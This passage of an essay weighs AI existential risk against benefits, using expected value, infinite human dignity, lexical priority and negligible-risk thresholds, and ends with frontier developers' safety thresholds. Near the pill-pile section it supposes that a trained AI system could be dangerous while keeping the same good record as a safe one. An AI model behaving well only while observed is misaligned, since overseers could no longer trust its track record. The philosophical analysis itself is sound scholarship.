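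Riedener's argument is weaker in the grant case. The duty not to kill by carelessness applies to the driver of the car, but it does not obviously require a bystander to pay for better brakes. The foundation is like the bystander, because it has not built any AI. Riedener avoids this problem by treating humanity as one agent that is endangering itself, and he says he is mainly asking what humanity ought to do, not what any individual ought to do. Yet he concludes that Christians have strong reasons to give money to reduce existential risk rather than to disaster relief, even if this leaves much less for traditional charity.

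That step needs more support. A foundation that funds the rescue of 2,000 people could accept that humanity has a perfect duty to avoid destroying itself and still say that this duty falls mainly on those who build and regulate AI. The foundation's own duty would then look more like charity, and Riedener accepts that Christian charity may favour the people closest to us.

The duty is also vague about how much care is enough. Drivers must stop at red lights, but they do not have to stay at home, although that would be safer. Calling the duty perfect means that nobody may set it aside, but it does not determine whether humanity should spend 1% or 15% of its income on safety. Jones's model is an attempt to answer that question.

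### Catholic objections to adding up consequences

John Paul II made the best-known Catholic case against deciding by consequences in his encyclical *Veritatis Splendor* (1993). He was responding to Catholic moral theologians who thought an act could be right if its good effects were in proportion to the bad ones. In paragraph 77 he accepts that responsible people must consider the consequences of their acts, but denies that this is enough to show whether an act is right, because he holds that some acts, such as killing the innocent, are wrong in themselves. He also doubts that anyone could complete the calculation, because nobody can trace all the effects of an act or say what measure to use in comparing them.

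On his view, the company may not ignore the chance of catastrophe. Releasing software is not wrong in itself, so whether this release is right depends a good deal on its circumstances, including what it might do to 8 billion people. His doubts about measurement apply to the trillion dollars as much as to the deaths.

Three Catholic philosophers, John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, applied this kind of reasoning to a catastrophe in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). During the Cold War, some people defended nuclear weapons by arguing that a small chance of nuclear war was better than Soviet domination, and others argued the reverse. The three philosophers thought neither side could weigh these outcomes against each other, because goods such as life, freedom and friendship have no common measure. They argued that Western countries had to give up deterrence, even if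 the consequences were bad, because it required a willingness to kill innocent people.

The company in the release case does not threaten to kill anyone, so the reason Finnis and his colleagues give for condemning deterrence does not apply to it. Their objection to the sum does apply, because the company compares lives with material goods. That objection has less force against the grant case, where there are lives on both sides. People who weigh risks will also say that governments had to choose some policy on nuclear weapons, and that a rough comparison was better than none. Finnis and his colleagues could answer that they did choose one, and that a favourable total would not have changed their minds.

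Wygnanski takes a different worry about longtermist thinking from the theologian Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI. Ratzinger warned Christians not to confuse hope in God's kingdom with hope in a future world that people could perfect by themselves. Longtermist totals are so large because they assume a very long and very good human future. A Christian may want that future and work to protect it, as Wygnanski does, without believing that present lives have meaning only if it comes about.

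These writers object that the sum is incomplete, that it cannot justify a wrong act, or that it rests on the wrong hope. None of those objections rules out asking how likely a catastrophe is. Riedener thinks Aquinas lacked the concept of expected value, and that people today should use it, or something like it, to judge whether a good is in proportion to a foreseen harm. Aquinas wrote that harmful consequences do not make an act worse if they follow only seldom and by accident. Riedener replies that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they would hit someone only 5% of the time.

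With stones, a 5% chance of one death is easy enough to compare with other ordinary risks. The comparison is much harder with extinction, which Riedener describes as a loss different in kind from any other. He gives no rule for weighing that loss when its probability is 1 in 80,000.

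## What happens when infinite value enters an expected-value sum

Riedener sees extinction as a loss different in kind from any other. The obvious way to express this mathematically is to give the loss infinite value. Neither Kant nor the Dicastery proposes this, but a company that wanted to honour infinite dignity in the release case might take "infinite" literally and replace the $10 million with ∞.

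### Ties and undefined results

The simplest way to calculate with infinity is to use the extended real numbers, which are the ordinary numbers together with ∞ and −∞. Adding or subtracting an ordinary amount leaves ∞ unchanged, and so does multiplying it by any positive number, however small. The release case becomes:

- Release: $1,000,000,000,000 − p × 8,000,000,000 × ∞ = −∞
- Hold back: 0

Holding back is better for every p above zero. This holds whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 80,000 or 1 in 80 billion, and whether the benefit is one trillion dollars or a thousand trillion.

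This ban works only if holding back is perfectly safe. Suppose that without the new AI, a hospital has to keep using an older program, which creates a one-in-a-billion chance that a patient dies. Holding back then also has an expected value of −∞, because a billionth of ∞ is still ∞. The two options tie, so a rule that permits any act with the highest expected value permits both, even if the AI is 99% likely to kill everyone. Every real alternative puts somebody at some risk, so under this rule, infinite value doesn't rule out any release, however dangerous.

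The grant case also ends in a tie. The rescue grant is worth 2,000 × ∞ = ∞ and the safety grant is worth 8,000 × ∞ = ∞. Even a grant with one chance in a trillion of saving one person is worth ∞.

Durham and Pruss, in *How Infinitely Valuable Could a Person Be?*, describe a lifeguard who can try to save ten swimmers, with a 99% chance of success, or one other swimmer, with a 1% chance. If each person has infinite value, both attempts have infinite expected value, though any lifeguard would try to save the ten. They add that if a nuclear war killed everyone except one person, humanity's total value would be infinite before and after, so the war would destroy no value. Adding up the deaths instead gives an infinite loss. An AI catastrophe with a single survivor would produce the same two results.

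In Smith's example, a patient will die without treatment, and a doctor has three medicines that would all cure him. Their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million. The doctor plainly ought to choose the last. But if a death has infinite disvalue, all three medicines have an expected value of −∞, and so does letting the patient die untreated. Smith follows Chad Lee-Stronach in calling this a problem of permissiveness. Options that tie for the highest expected value are all permissible, so the doctor is permitted to give even the medicine with a 20% chance of killing the patient. Some philosophers would instead call it a dilemma in which everything the doctor can do is wrong.

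Sometimes the calculation gives no answer, not even a tie. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, consider a coin toss that brings infinite value on heads and infinite disvalue on tails. Anyone would rather toss a coin that lands heads 90% of the time than one that does so 10% of the time. But both gambles have an expected value of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined because no answer is consistent with the other rules for arithmetic with ∞. The release case takes this form if the AI's benefits include saving a life. Its expected value is then (1 − p) × ∞ − p × ∞, which is undefined for any p between 0 and 1.

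### The same fault in Pascal's Wager

Philosophers know this problem best from an argument by the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, published after his death in 1662. If God exists, a person who commits to a religious life gains salvation, which Pascal took to be infinitely good. If God does not exist, the person loses at most something finite. Any positive probability that God exists therefore gives the religious life infinite expected value, while the alternative has only finite value. Pascal concluded that a rational person should wager for God.

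Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that this conclusion does not follow even if all the premises are true. Half of ∞ is ∞, so wagering for God only if a coin lands heads has the same expected value as wagering for God outright. The same is true of wagering only if a die lands on six, or only after winning next week's lottery. Even going out for a beer instead has infinite expected value, because the person has some chance of becoming religious later. Pascal's argument was supposed to work however small the probability of God's existence, and for the same reason it works equally well for almost any course of action.

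The argument that any probability p of catastrophe above zero forbids releasing an AI is Pascal's wager with catastrophe in place of salvation. But a company that locks its AI away still leaves some chance that a later board will release it or a thief will copy it, so locking it away also has an expected value of −∞.

George Schlesinger proposed breaking the ties by choosing the most likely route to an infinite good. Hájek replies that this changes Pascal's argument instead of rescuing it. The rule would also lead to bad decisions about infinite losses, because one death and 8 billion deaths count as the same loss. If holding back the AI had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing one patient, and releasing it had a 1-in-80,000 chance of killing everyone, the rule would require the company to release it.

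Standard expected utility theory avoids these problems by excluding infinite values. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* explains one of the theory's assumptions, the continuity axiom, with a dial. If B ranks between A and C, and the dial controls the chance of getting C instead of A, then at some setting the gamble is exactly as good as B. In the release case, A is catastrophe, B is holding back and C is a safe trillion dollars. Accepting the axiom therefore means accepting that some chance of catastrophe is exactly worth the money. People who believe in infinite dignity deny this, so citing the axiom against them assumes the point in dispute.

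A very large finite value can give many of the same results as an infinite one. Hájek notes that Pascal needed to persuade only a finite number of people, so a finite reward could have been enough if it was large enough to persuade the most sceptical of them. Similarly, a value of $125 trillion per life would rule out the release at any probability above 1 in a trillion and still rank the medicines and the grants correctly, but it would also still be a price in Kant's sense.

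### Why infinity seems to explain equality

In *How Valuable Could a Person Be?* (2020), Bailey and Rasmussen defend the idea that a person's value is literally infinite, for a reason unrelated to risk. They think all people are equally and extremely valuable, and they ask what could explain this.

As Durham and Pruss report the argument, a shared finite value would be strangely arbitrary, whether it was 10 units or 10 million. It would also leave people unequal in overall value, if that is what they are worth for their own sake plus what they are worth for their effects. During a pandemic, a lung specialist can do far more good than most of her neighbours, so her total should be higher. If people have infinite value for their own sake, the difference disappears, because ∞ + 5 and ∞ + 500 are both ∞.

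However, the same property produces the ties. If adding the specialist's usefulness to ∞ makes no difference, neither does adding 6,000 people to the 2,000 the foundation can rescue. Durham and Pruss also point out that the argument for equality works only if infinite values cannot lie close together. If one infinitely valuable person could be worth slightly more than another, infinity would no longer explain why everyone is equal.

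### Walden's argument from the value of things

Walden starts from infinite value and reaches the opposite conclusion, that nobody can put persons into the sum at all. He takes the phrase "great beyond all comparison" from Kant's description of the infinite in the *Critique of Judgment*. By a "thing" he means something whose value depends entirely on its relation to persons, for example because they want it or can use it. His argument has two principles:

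- Transcendence: every person is worth at least as much as any possible thing.
- Open-endedness: for any finite amount of value, there could be a thing worth more.

Suppose a person had a finite value, say a billion units. Open-endedness implies that something could be worth more than a billion, and Transcendence implies that nothing could. The same contradiction follows from any other finite number, so the value of a person must be infinite. Walden then adds a premise he finds in older philosophy, that infinite quantities cannot be compared, and concludes that the value of persons is incomparable.

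The added premise has a long history. Aristotle thought that comparing two collections required finishing the count of each, which is impossible if they have no end. Galileo noticed that there seem to be fewer square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) than whole numbers, since most whole numbers are not squares. Yet every whole number has exactly one square, so the two collections can be paired off. Since the squares are fewer by one test and equal in number by the other, comparing infinite sizes seems to make no sense.

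In the nineteenth century the mathematician Georg Cantor made sense of infinite size by keeping only the pairing test, which counts two collections as the same size if their members pair off with none left over. By this test there are as many square numbers as whole numbers, and their size is called ℵ₀ (aleph-null). Cantor also proved that there are more points on a line than whole numbers, and that for every infinite size there is a larger one.

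Walden himself raises the resulting objection that infinite value need not prevent comparison. If every person had the value ℵ₀, we could say precisely that all persons are equal and worth more than anything finite. We could even assign a few supposed natural aristocrats the next larger infinity, ℵ₁.

He replies by extending Open-endedness to infinite values. He imagines George, who finds mathematical sets beautiful in proportion to their size. Because there is no largest set, the value of the sets George admires has no limit. If George is possible, then for every size in Cantor's hierarchy, something could have greater value. Combined with Transcendence, this rules out ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and every later size as the value of a person, just as the original argument ruled out a billion.

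Cantor called what lies beyond the whole hierarchy of infinite sizes the absolutely infinite. The collection of all sets is an example. A set always has more subsets than members, so a set containing every set would have to be larger than itself. Mathematicians conclude that no such set exists and that the collection has no size to compare with others. Walden thinks the same is true of the value of humanity, and that assigning it any size, even an infinite one, leads to contradiction.

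### Is the value of things unbounded?

Walden admits that Open-endedness is the more controversial of his two principles. His first defence is that even very valuable things can be improved. A serum that cures one plague would be better if it cured two, and better still without side effects. A sceptic can answer that improvement stops mattering once everyone is healthy and has what they want. Jones's models of AI risk cap wellbeing in this way when γ is 2 or more. If all possible things together were worth at most a million units to someone, that person could be worth two million, which is above every price but still finite.

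Walden next argues that if seeing a painting is worth a little to one person, it is worth more than any given amount to enough people. But this does not fit well with his defence of Transcendence, where he argues that a thing cannot be worth more than whatever gives it value, as $300 cannot be worth more than everything it could buy. If a billion people give the painting its value, it follows only that the billion together are worth at least as much as the painting, not that any one of them is. Each might have a modest finite value, and their total value would still exceed the painting's as the number of people grew.

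A single person must therefore be able to value something without limit. Walden illustrates this with Veronica, who is alone in her world and loves tea. Whenever she asks herself whether tea is really valuable, she decides that it is and raises its value by 25 percent. She asks again after half a minute, then after another quarter of a minute, then an eighth, and so on. After 62 rounds, a cup that was worth one cracker is worth over a million. The value passes every finite number before the minute is up, and Veronica must be worth at least as much as her tea.

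Walden explains the tea's value by how many crackers Veronica would exchange for it, but an exchange rate can also rise because crackers are losing their value. He concedes that Veronica may be irrational, and an irrational decision that something has unlimited value probably can't give it that value. Even if it can, his argument shows only that Veronica is infinitely valuable. To extend the conclusion to everyone else, he has to assume either that other people are worth as much as she is or that they share her power to value things without limit. He prefers the second assumption because he thinks nothing in principle constrains human valuing. People who think that some things deserve only so much value will reject this view of human freedom.

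The conclusion also seems to undermine the principle it came from. Transcendence compares persons with things and ranks persons at least as high. If no such comparison is possible, Transcendence cannot be true as stated. Walden could treat Transcendence as a step in showing why assigning any size to a person's value fails, but he would then need other grounds for saying that persons stand above things.

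Even if Walden is right, his conclusion offers little help with either decision. He compares the proper response to persons with the experience of the sublime, such as feeling both overwhelmed and uplifted by the mountains of Glen Coe in Scotland. He thinks that when we face a person, we should feel how hopeless it is to fit everything of value onto one scale of prices. He says this gives no "rules or formulae for acting". A director who felt it would be ashamed of valuing a life at $10 million, but would still have to vote on the release.

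The grant case is harder still. In an earlier paper, *Incomparable Numbers* (2020), Walden argues that sound moral reasoning cannot rely on comparing the value of a person with the value of anything else, including another person. He allows that such comparisons may be true. But on his view, the foundation could not choose the safety grant on the grounds that 8,000 people are worth more than 2,000. It would need some other reason to take the numbers into account.

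### Hyperreal and surreal values

Other philosophers keep the infinite value and change the arithmetic. Using Cantor's infinite sizes would bring back the ties, because ℵ₀ + ℵ₀ = ℵ₀. The hyperreal numbers, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s, and the surreal numbers, which John Conway developed in the 1970s, avoid this problem because they contain infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of school algebra.

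Conway builds each number from two sets of earlier numbers, one on its left and one on its right. Zero has nothing on either side, and 1 has zero on its left and nothing on its right. The number ω (omega) has every whole number from 0 up on its left and nothing on its right, so it is larger than all of them. The same method gives ω − 1, which is smaller than ω but still infinite, and ω/2, 2ω and ω². It also gives 1/ω, an infinitesimal, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. In this system ω − ω is 0. The answer to Phil Lawler's question about infinity minus five is infinity in the extended real numbers and ω − 5 in Conway's system.

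Chen and Rubio prove that a person whose preferences satisfy suitably adapted versions of the usual axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility with surreal values. Writing M for the infinite worth of one person, the examples now come out as follows:

- The medicines score −0.2M, −0.01M and −0.00000001M, so the safest is the best.
- The rescue grant is worth 2,000M and the safety grant 8,000M, so the safety grant wins by four to one, as it did with finite values.
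- The release at 1 in 80,000 scores $1 trillion − 100,000M, against 0 if holding back is perfectly safe.

The release is therefore wrong, and it remains wrong even if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a trillion, because the expected loss of 0.008M is still infinite and outweighs the trillion dollars. If holding back also leads to deaths, the company has to compare the expected deaths. It should release the AI if holding back would lead to 100,001 expected deaths and hold back if it would lead to 99,999. The trillion dollars would matter only at exactly 100,000, where they would break the tie.

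If a life has infinite value, money could outweigh a risk to it only if that risk were infinitesimal. Hájek discusses this possibility for Pascal's Wager, where a 1/ω chance of a reward of ω is worth just 1. It might make sense to give each ticket in an infinite lottery an infinitesimal chance of winning. But estimates of AI risk are not infinitesimal, since even one in a trillion trillion is an ordinary real number.

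For the same reason, the road authority would have to build its $500 million barrier even if it prevented only a millionth of an expected death. It could pay for a park or a concert hall only once no further spending could make anybody safer. Smith prefers giving lives lexical priority over other goods to giving them infinite value, but this has the same consequence unless the authority may ignore very small risks.

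The new arithmetic also fails to explain why people are equal. M + 500 is greater than M + 5, so a person's usefulness counts again. Durham and Pruss accept that people are only relatively equal, meaning that any difference in their worth is an infinitesimal fraction of the whole. They are even willing to say that Mother Teresa had more value for her own sake than Stalin. Even if everyone were worth exactly M for their own sake, a lifeguard who could save only one of two swimmers would have to choose the more useful one rather than toss a coin.

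This table compares four ways of assigning value to persons. The tests in the first three columns adapt ones that Durham and Pruss propose:

| Value of a person | Prefers the safest medicine | Prefers 8,000 lives to 2,000 | Usefulness leaves total worth equal | Money can outweigh a small risk to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A single infinity | No | No | Yes | No |
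| One of Cantor's sizes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperreal or surreal | Yes | Yes | Only approximately | No, at any ordinary probability |

Hájek thinks any version of Pascal's Wager faces this kind of choice. If nothing added to salvation can improve it, then halving the chance of salvation doesn't make an act worse, and expected value no longer ranks the acts. Expected value can rank them if halving the chance does matter, but then salvation can also be improved, so it is no longer the best possible thing. If salvation is worth ω, for example, we can describe a reward worth ω², which is infinitely better.

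Giving each person the value M also fails to capture human dignity. M is one point on a scale that includes the larger values 2M and M², so a thing worth M² would be worth more than any person. Any two people would also be exact equivalents, so each would have a price in Kant's sense, even though no amount of money could pay it.

Durham and Pruss ask what unit the infinite value is measured in. If the unit is Joe Biden, they observe, at least one person has a value of 1. A person's value is infinite only relative to something else, and they suggest comparing it with ordinary events such as having lunch or spraining an ankle. The claim then means that a person is worth more than any finite number of such events. This is much clearer than "infinite", but it still ranks persons against things and treats dignity as an amount.

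### If dignity is not an amount

In the blog post *What does it mean for persons to have infinite value?*, Pruss (2021) writes that "we shouldn't think of values as numbers", partly because numbers leave no room for incomparability. He thinks being at least as valuable as something is more basic than having a certain amount of value. One could then rank a person above any number of lunches without assigning the person a value of M or ∞. But that ranking does not settle the release case, where a 1-in-80,000 chance of killing everyone must be ranked against a trillion dollars.

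A more thorough reply is that dignity is not a magnitude. Bader takes it to be a status, and the Dicastery mostly uses "infinite" to mean that dignity holds in all circumstances and that nobody can lose it. On either account, multiplying dignity by a probability makes no more sense than saying that a man with a 50% chance of surviving an operation has half a citizenship.

Leaving dignity out of the sum removes the paradoxes. The doctor gives the safest medicine because she wants her patient to live, and she compares his chances of survival without assigning any value to his dignity. Her calculation then has no infinite term to outweigh the others. And because dignity is not added up across people, humanity has no total value that stays the same when all but one of its members die.

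The reply also removes the argument that infinite dignity forbids any release with a probability of catastrophe above zero. That argument multiplies p by ∞, so someone who calls the multiplication meaningless cannot keep its conclusion. They also cannot use the surreal calculation to prefer the safety grant, since 2,000M and 8,000M are no longer meaningful amounts. The reply tells the company not to assign a life a value of $10 million or ∞, but does not yet settle whether a chance of 1 in 80,000 is too high.

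## Whether a risk to life can be small enough to accept

A company can put lives ahead of money without setting an exchange rate between them. It compares its options by the expected number of deaths from each, and considers money only if those numbers are equal. This is lexical priority applied to risky decisions. The name comes from the way a lexicon orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same.

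### Lives first, money second

Smith writes the ranking as a two-part score. In his example a death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1). Anyone comparing two outcomes looks at the left-hand number and uses the right-hand number only to break a tie, so a million headaches, at (0, −1,000,000), are still better than one death. A headache has no moral weight until someone has taken appropriate precautions against loss of life, but this does not make a death infinitely worse than a headache. The scheme also removes the ties that infinite value produced, so the doctor with three medicines must give the safest.

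In the release case the lives score is the expected number of deaths, with a minus sign, and the money score is in dollars:

- Release: (−p × 8,000,000,000, +1,000,000,000,000)
- Hold back: (0, 0)

The release's lives score is negative whenever p is above zero, so holding back ranks higher however large the benefit, as it did when a life had infinite value.

Holding back may also cause deaths. Suppose the AI would speed up medical research, and 300,000 patients would die because of a delay. Holding back then scores (−300,000, 0), while releasing at a risk of 1 in 80,000 scores −100,000 for lives, so the company should release. The break-even risk is 300,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or about 1 in 26,700. The trillion dollars does not affect that figure, because lexical priority removes the price of a life from the calculation. The company still has to estimate probabilities, multiply them by deaths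 and compare the products.

A Kantian might object that the lives score does not distinguish people the company kills if the release goes wrong from patients who die of disease during the delay. Smith's scheme allows scores with more than two parts, so the company could rank killings first, other deaths second and money third. Releasing would then lose again at any p, however many patients died waiting. Lexical priority does not determine whether killings should rank above other deaths, and in this example that choice matters more than whether p is 1 in 80,000 or 1 in a million. It matters less in the grant case, because the foundation kills nobody whichever grant it makes, and under either ranking it would compare 8,000 expected lives with 2,000.

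### The objection from small risks

Smith describes someone who could drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. The drive has a 1-in-10-million chance of killing somebody. If any chance of a death outranks any number of headaches, the driver must stay at home. By the same reasoning, nobody could drive to a concert, and the road authority would again have to spend all its money on safety barriers.

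Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (a different philosopher from Martin Smith) pressed this kind of objection against absolute moral rules in 2006, and Michael Huemer pressed it against lexical priority in 2010. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, explains the difficulty with a case in which the continual torture of one innocent child would secure everyone else's happiness. Many people would refuse, whatever the benefit. But they also need to know what to do if an act only might lead to the torture, and the obvious rules all fail:

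- If they refuse to take any chance of it, they can do almost nothing, because nearly every act has some tiny chance of leading to something terrible.
- If they refuse only when the torture is certain, the rule never applies, because nothing is ever quite certain.
- If they refuse only above a fixed probability, they may take a permitted risk every week until the total risk is far above the limit.

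Jackson and Smith had in mind the kind of absolutism they found in Kant and the Catholic tradition, which holds that the wrongness of certain acts is "independent of the nature of any available alternatives". Lee-Stronach proves that the critics are right about this kind. He shows that no theory that judges each act purely by its own features can meet all four of these conditions: it must give a verdict on every act, condemn some acts that are not certain to break the rule, permit some acts that might break it, and treat morally equivalent acts alike.

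He argues that other absolutist theories can avoid the problem. A theory can, for example, condemn an act when an alternative would have involved less wrongdoing. The two-part score similarly rules out releasing the AI only because holding it back has a better lives score. A company that had no safer option could release the AI without breaking the rule. But this kind of theory is still extremely demanding as long as every small difference in risk counts, and the driver still has to leave the friend with a headache.

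### Risks small enough to ignore

A natural response is to let people disregard very small risks. In *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Bjorndahl, London and Zollman observe that Kantians have mostly discussed tragic conflicts between one person and another, and have neglected choices between a material benefit and a risk to somebody's dignity. The release case is a choice of this neglected kind. Bjorndahl et al. propose a notion of "morally insignificant risk", so that a Kantian can make such choices and still hold that persons and things differ fundamentally in value.

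In a 2018 paper, Lee-Stronach suggested ignoring any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. Smith builds the threshold into the decision rule itself. Someone following his rule lists the possible outcomes of each act, crosses out those below the threshold, adjusts the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then compares the two-part scores. With a threshold of 1 in 5 million, the driver may disregard the 1-in-10-million chance of a fatal accident. Both acts then score zero for lives, and buying the painkillers scores higher overall because it cures the headache. If the driver learned that the brakes were faulty, the chance of a fatal accident would rise above the threshold and count again. Smith holds only that people may disregard these risks, so a more cautious driver does nothing wrong by counting them.

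It is less clear what makes a risk insignificant for a Kantian, but it cannot be the size of the benefit. Suppose a company may accept a 1 in a million risk of killing all 8 billion people for $1 trillion, and a 1 in 100,000 risk for $10 trillion. Both limits come to $125 million per expected death, so the company has put a price on a life.

A threshold that ignores the benefit avoids this, but it has the odd result that the company may release the AI to gain a single dollar once the chance of killing everyone falls below the threshold.

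Lee-Stronach and Smith both allow the threshold to vary with the moral stakes, and Lee-Stronach also mentions pressure of time and resources. One could also compare a risk with those people impose on each other every day. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most of those pedestrians also drive or depend on people who do. This defence is much weaker for an AI company, because hardly anyone else can put the company's owners at a similar risk in return.

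### A pile of pills

Smith also finds a serious problem with the threshold rule, including his own first version of it. Suppose a pile holds 10 million pills that look the same, but one is poison and the rest cure headaches. Under a threshold of 1 in 5 million, someone may pick a pill at random for a friend with a headache, because the chance of poisoning the friend is only 1 in 10 million.

Now put ten poisoned pills in the pile. The chance of poisoning the friend is 1 in a million, which is above the threshold. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is still 1 in 10 million, so the answer depends on how one lists the outcomes:

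| How the outcomes are listed | Chance of each poisoning outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One poisoned pill in the pile | 1 in 10 million | Permitted |
| Ten poisoned pills, as a single outcome | 1 in a million | Wrong |
| Ten poisoned pills, as ten outcomes | 1 in 10 million each | Permitted |
| Every pill as its own outcome, painkillers included | 1 in 10 million each | No answer, since every outcome is below the threshold |

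Smith shows that the seemingly sensible policy of grouping the ten poisonings together because they are equally bad leads to an absurd result. Suppose one poisoned pill would kill one person, another two, and so on up to ten. The outcomes are no longer equally bad, so we have to count them separately, and the probability of each falls below the threshold. Under this policy, handing over a pill was wrong when the ten pills would each kill one person. It is now permissible, even though the expected number of deaths is five and a half times as high.

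Listing the outcomes in as much detail as possible is no better, because the rule then excludes every outcome and gives no answer. Lee-Stronach tried to prevent this by comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome, so that at least one outcome always remains. Smith replies that dividing the outcomes further can still change which ones remain, and so change the rule's answer.

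The trouble arises because probability can be divided without limit. In Smith's other example, a person walks unprotected into a quarantine building and has an 80% chance of catching a disease within an hour. If that chance is spread evenly over the hour, it is about 1 in 4,500 for any given second. A visitor who disregards the risk for each second because it is so low has disregarded the entire 80% risk.

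### Abnormal outcomes

Smith's solution is to judge whether a risk is negligible by how much explanation the outcome would need if it happened. He calls risk measured this way normic risk. If a sober driver in a sound car killed someone on a short trip, there would have to be an explanation, such as a sudden illness or a cut brake cable. If someone picked the one poisoned pill at random from a pile, nothing would need explaining, since that pill was as likely to be picked as any other.

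Dividing an outcome into smaller pieces does not reduce its normic risk. Catching the disease in the twelfth second would be no more surprising than catching it at some point during the hour. Smith therefore uses abnormality to decide which outcomes to disregard and ordinary probability to score the rest. Under this rule, nobody may give someone a pill from a pile that contains any poison. He proves that listing the outcomes in more detail may change the verdicts at first, but makes no difference beyond a certain point.

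One difficulty is that Smith applies the rule even to a pile with one poisoned pill in a billion. The rule therefore forbids taking a pill but permits the drive to the pharmacy, which is a hundred times more dangerous. Smith himself raises a more serious difficulty, which is that a probable outcome can also be abnormal, and his rule could then permit people to disregard it. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, but leaves a full answer for another occasion.

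In the release case, the rule turns a dispute about how likely a catastrophe is into one about how surprising it would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would say that a special explanation would be needed if a superintelligence built with present methods did not kill everyone, but not if it did. Yann LeCun would presumably say the opposite.

The pile of pills also illustrates one worry about AI. Engineers train a modern system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. If training can produce dangerous systems as well as safe ones, and nobody can tell which it has produced, then releasing a system is like handing someone a pill from the pile. To avoid this, a company would have to understand its system well enough to explain what had gone wrong if it caused a catastrophe, as a mechanic can explain why a car failed. A long record of good behaviour might not be enough, because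 a dangerous system could have the same record.

### Two problems for a threshold in AI

Suppose a company may disregard any risk of death below 1 in a million. This figure is an illustration, and nobody cited here proposes it as a policy.

A driver who uses this threshold on a quiet road disregards at most a millionth of an expected death. The company in the release case puts 8 billion people at risk together, so if the risk is just under 1 in a million, it disregards nearly 8,000 expected deaths, about as many lives as the safety grant saves in expectation. Someone who weighs catastrophes in numbers would see this as an error by a factor of 8 billion. Even with the extinction risk capped at 0.000001, the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, especially if the planner cares nearly as much about the future as about the present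 and AI brings fast growth.

The company could lower the threshold as the number of people at risk rises. To disregard no more expected deaths than the driver does, it would need a threshold of 1 in 8 million billion, and no test could show that an AI was that safe. The lower threshold would also be an expected-value calculation in another form, since it fixes the number of expected deaths that one may disregard. A defender of the original threshold might answer that each person still faces a risk below 1 in a million, and that the risk is no greater for me when everyone else runs it too. That is true of each person's own chance of dying, but it leaves out that the release, unlike the driver's risk, could leave nobody alive.

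The other illustration involves many companies. If a thousand developers each impose an independent risk of 1 in a million, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000

That is nearly 8 million expected deaths. Every developer can truthfully say its own risk is within the limit, but the total is about a thousand times the limit. The same happens if one developer releases a thousand versions of its system. This problem also arises with the weekly torture risk, and it is why Lee-Stronach's condition about treating morally equivalent acts alike is so hard for a threshold rule to meet.

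He mentions two possible replies for the absolutist, who could insist that only one level of description is correct or deny that a series of acts is ever morally equivalent to one act. Neither is attractive here, because the people who would die in the catastrophe have no reason to care whether it came from one release or a thousand.

A regulator could instead apply the limit to the whole industry, which would leave each of the thousand developers a risk of 1 in a billion. It would have to decide what to do when another developer entered the market, and how to stop a company from claiming a larger share by splitting itself in two. It would also need to choose the period the limit covers, because 1 in a million per year comes to about 1 in 10,000 over a century.

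### The grant case under a threshold

Suppose the foundation in the grant case disregards any chance below 1 in 500,000. The safety grant lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in a million. If the threshold applies to the chance that the grant prevents a catastrophe, the foundation may disregard that chance, and the rescue grant is better by 2,000 lives to none.

The foundation could also list the possible outcomes of each grant. The probability of catastrophe is then 5% after the rescue grant and 4.9999% after the safety grant. Both are far above the threshold, so both count, and the safety grant is better because it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, compared with 2,000 for the rescue grant. This description is closer to Smith's rule, which applies the threshold to the outcomes of each act rather than to the difference between two acts.

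But the foundation could also describe a catastrophe by the minute in which it happens. If the 5% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance for each minute is about 1 in 105 million. Every possible catastrophe then falls below the threshold, so the rescue grant is again the better choice. If the foundation divides the safe outcomes as finely, they fall below the threshold too, and nothing is left to compare. On the normic version, describing catastrophes by the minute makes no difference. The foundation would have to ask whether an AI catastrophe would be abnormal, and someone who believes the risk is 5% may well think it would not be.

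The description that makes the safety grant worthless also raises the problem of the thousand developers in reverse. If 50,000 foundations could each remove one part in a million, together they could remove the whole 5% risk. But each could disregard its own contribution, leaving all 8 billion people in danger.

### Thresholds that companies and governments use

Companies and governments have nevertheless adopted thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and that 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement. The developers promised to define thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". A later campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, calls for clear and verifiable limits on risks that nobody should accept.

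Most of the resulting thresholds are not probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. These stand in for risk without stating the likelihood or severity of harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the cyber thresholds of three companies in July 2026:

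- OpenAI had two levels. Its "High" level covered a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its "Critical" level covered a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- Google DeepMind's threshold was a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is the language of expected value, but the threshold had no figure.
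- Anthropic had no cyber threshold. It had postponed setting one in an earlier version of its policy, and it dropped the category in February 2026.

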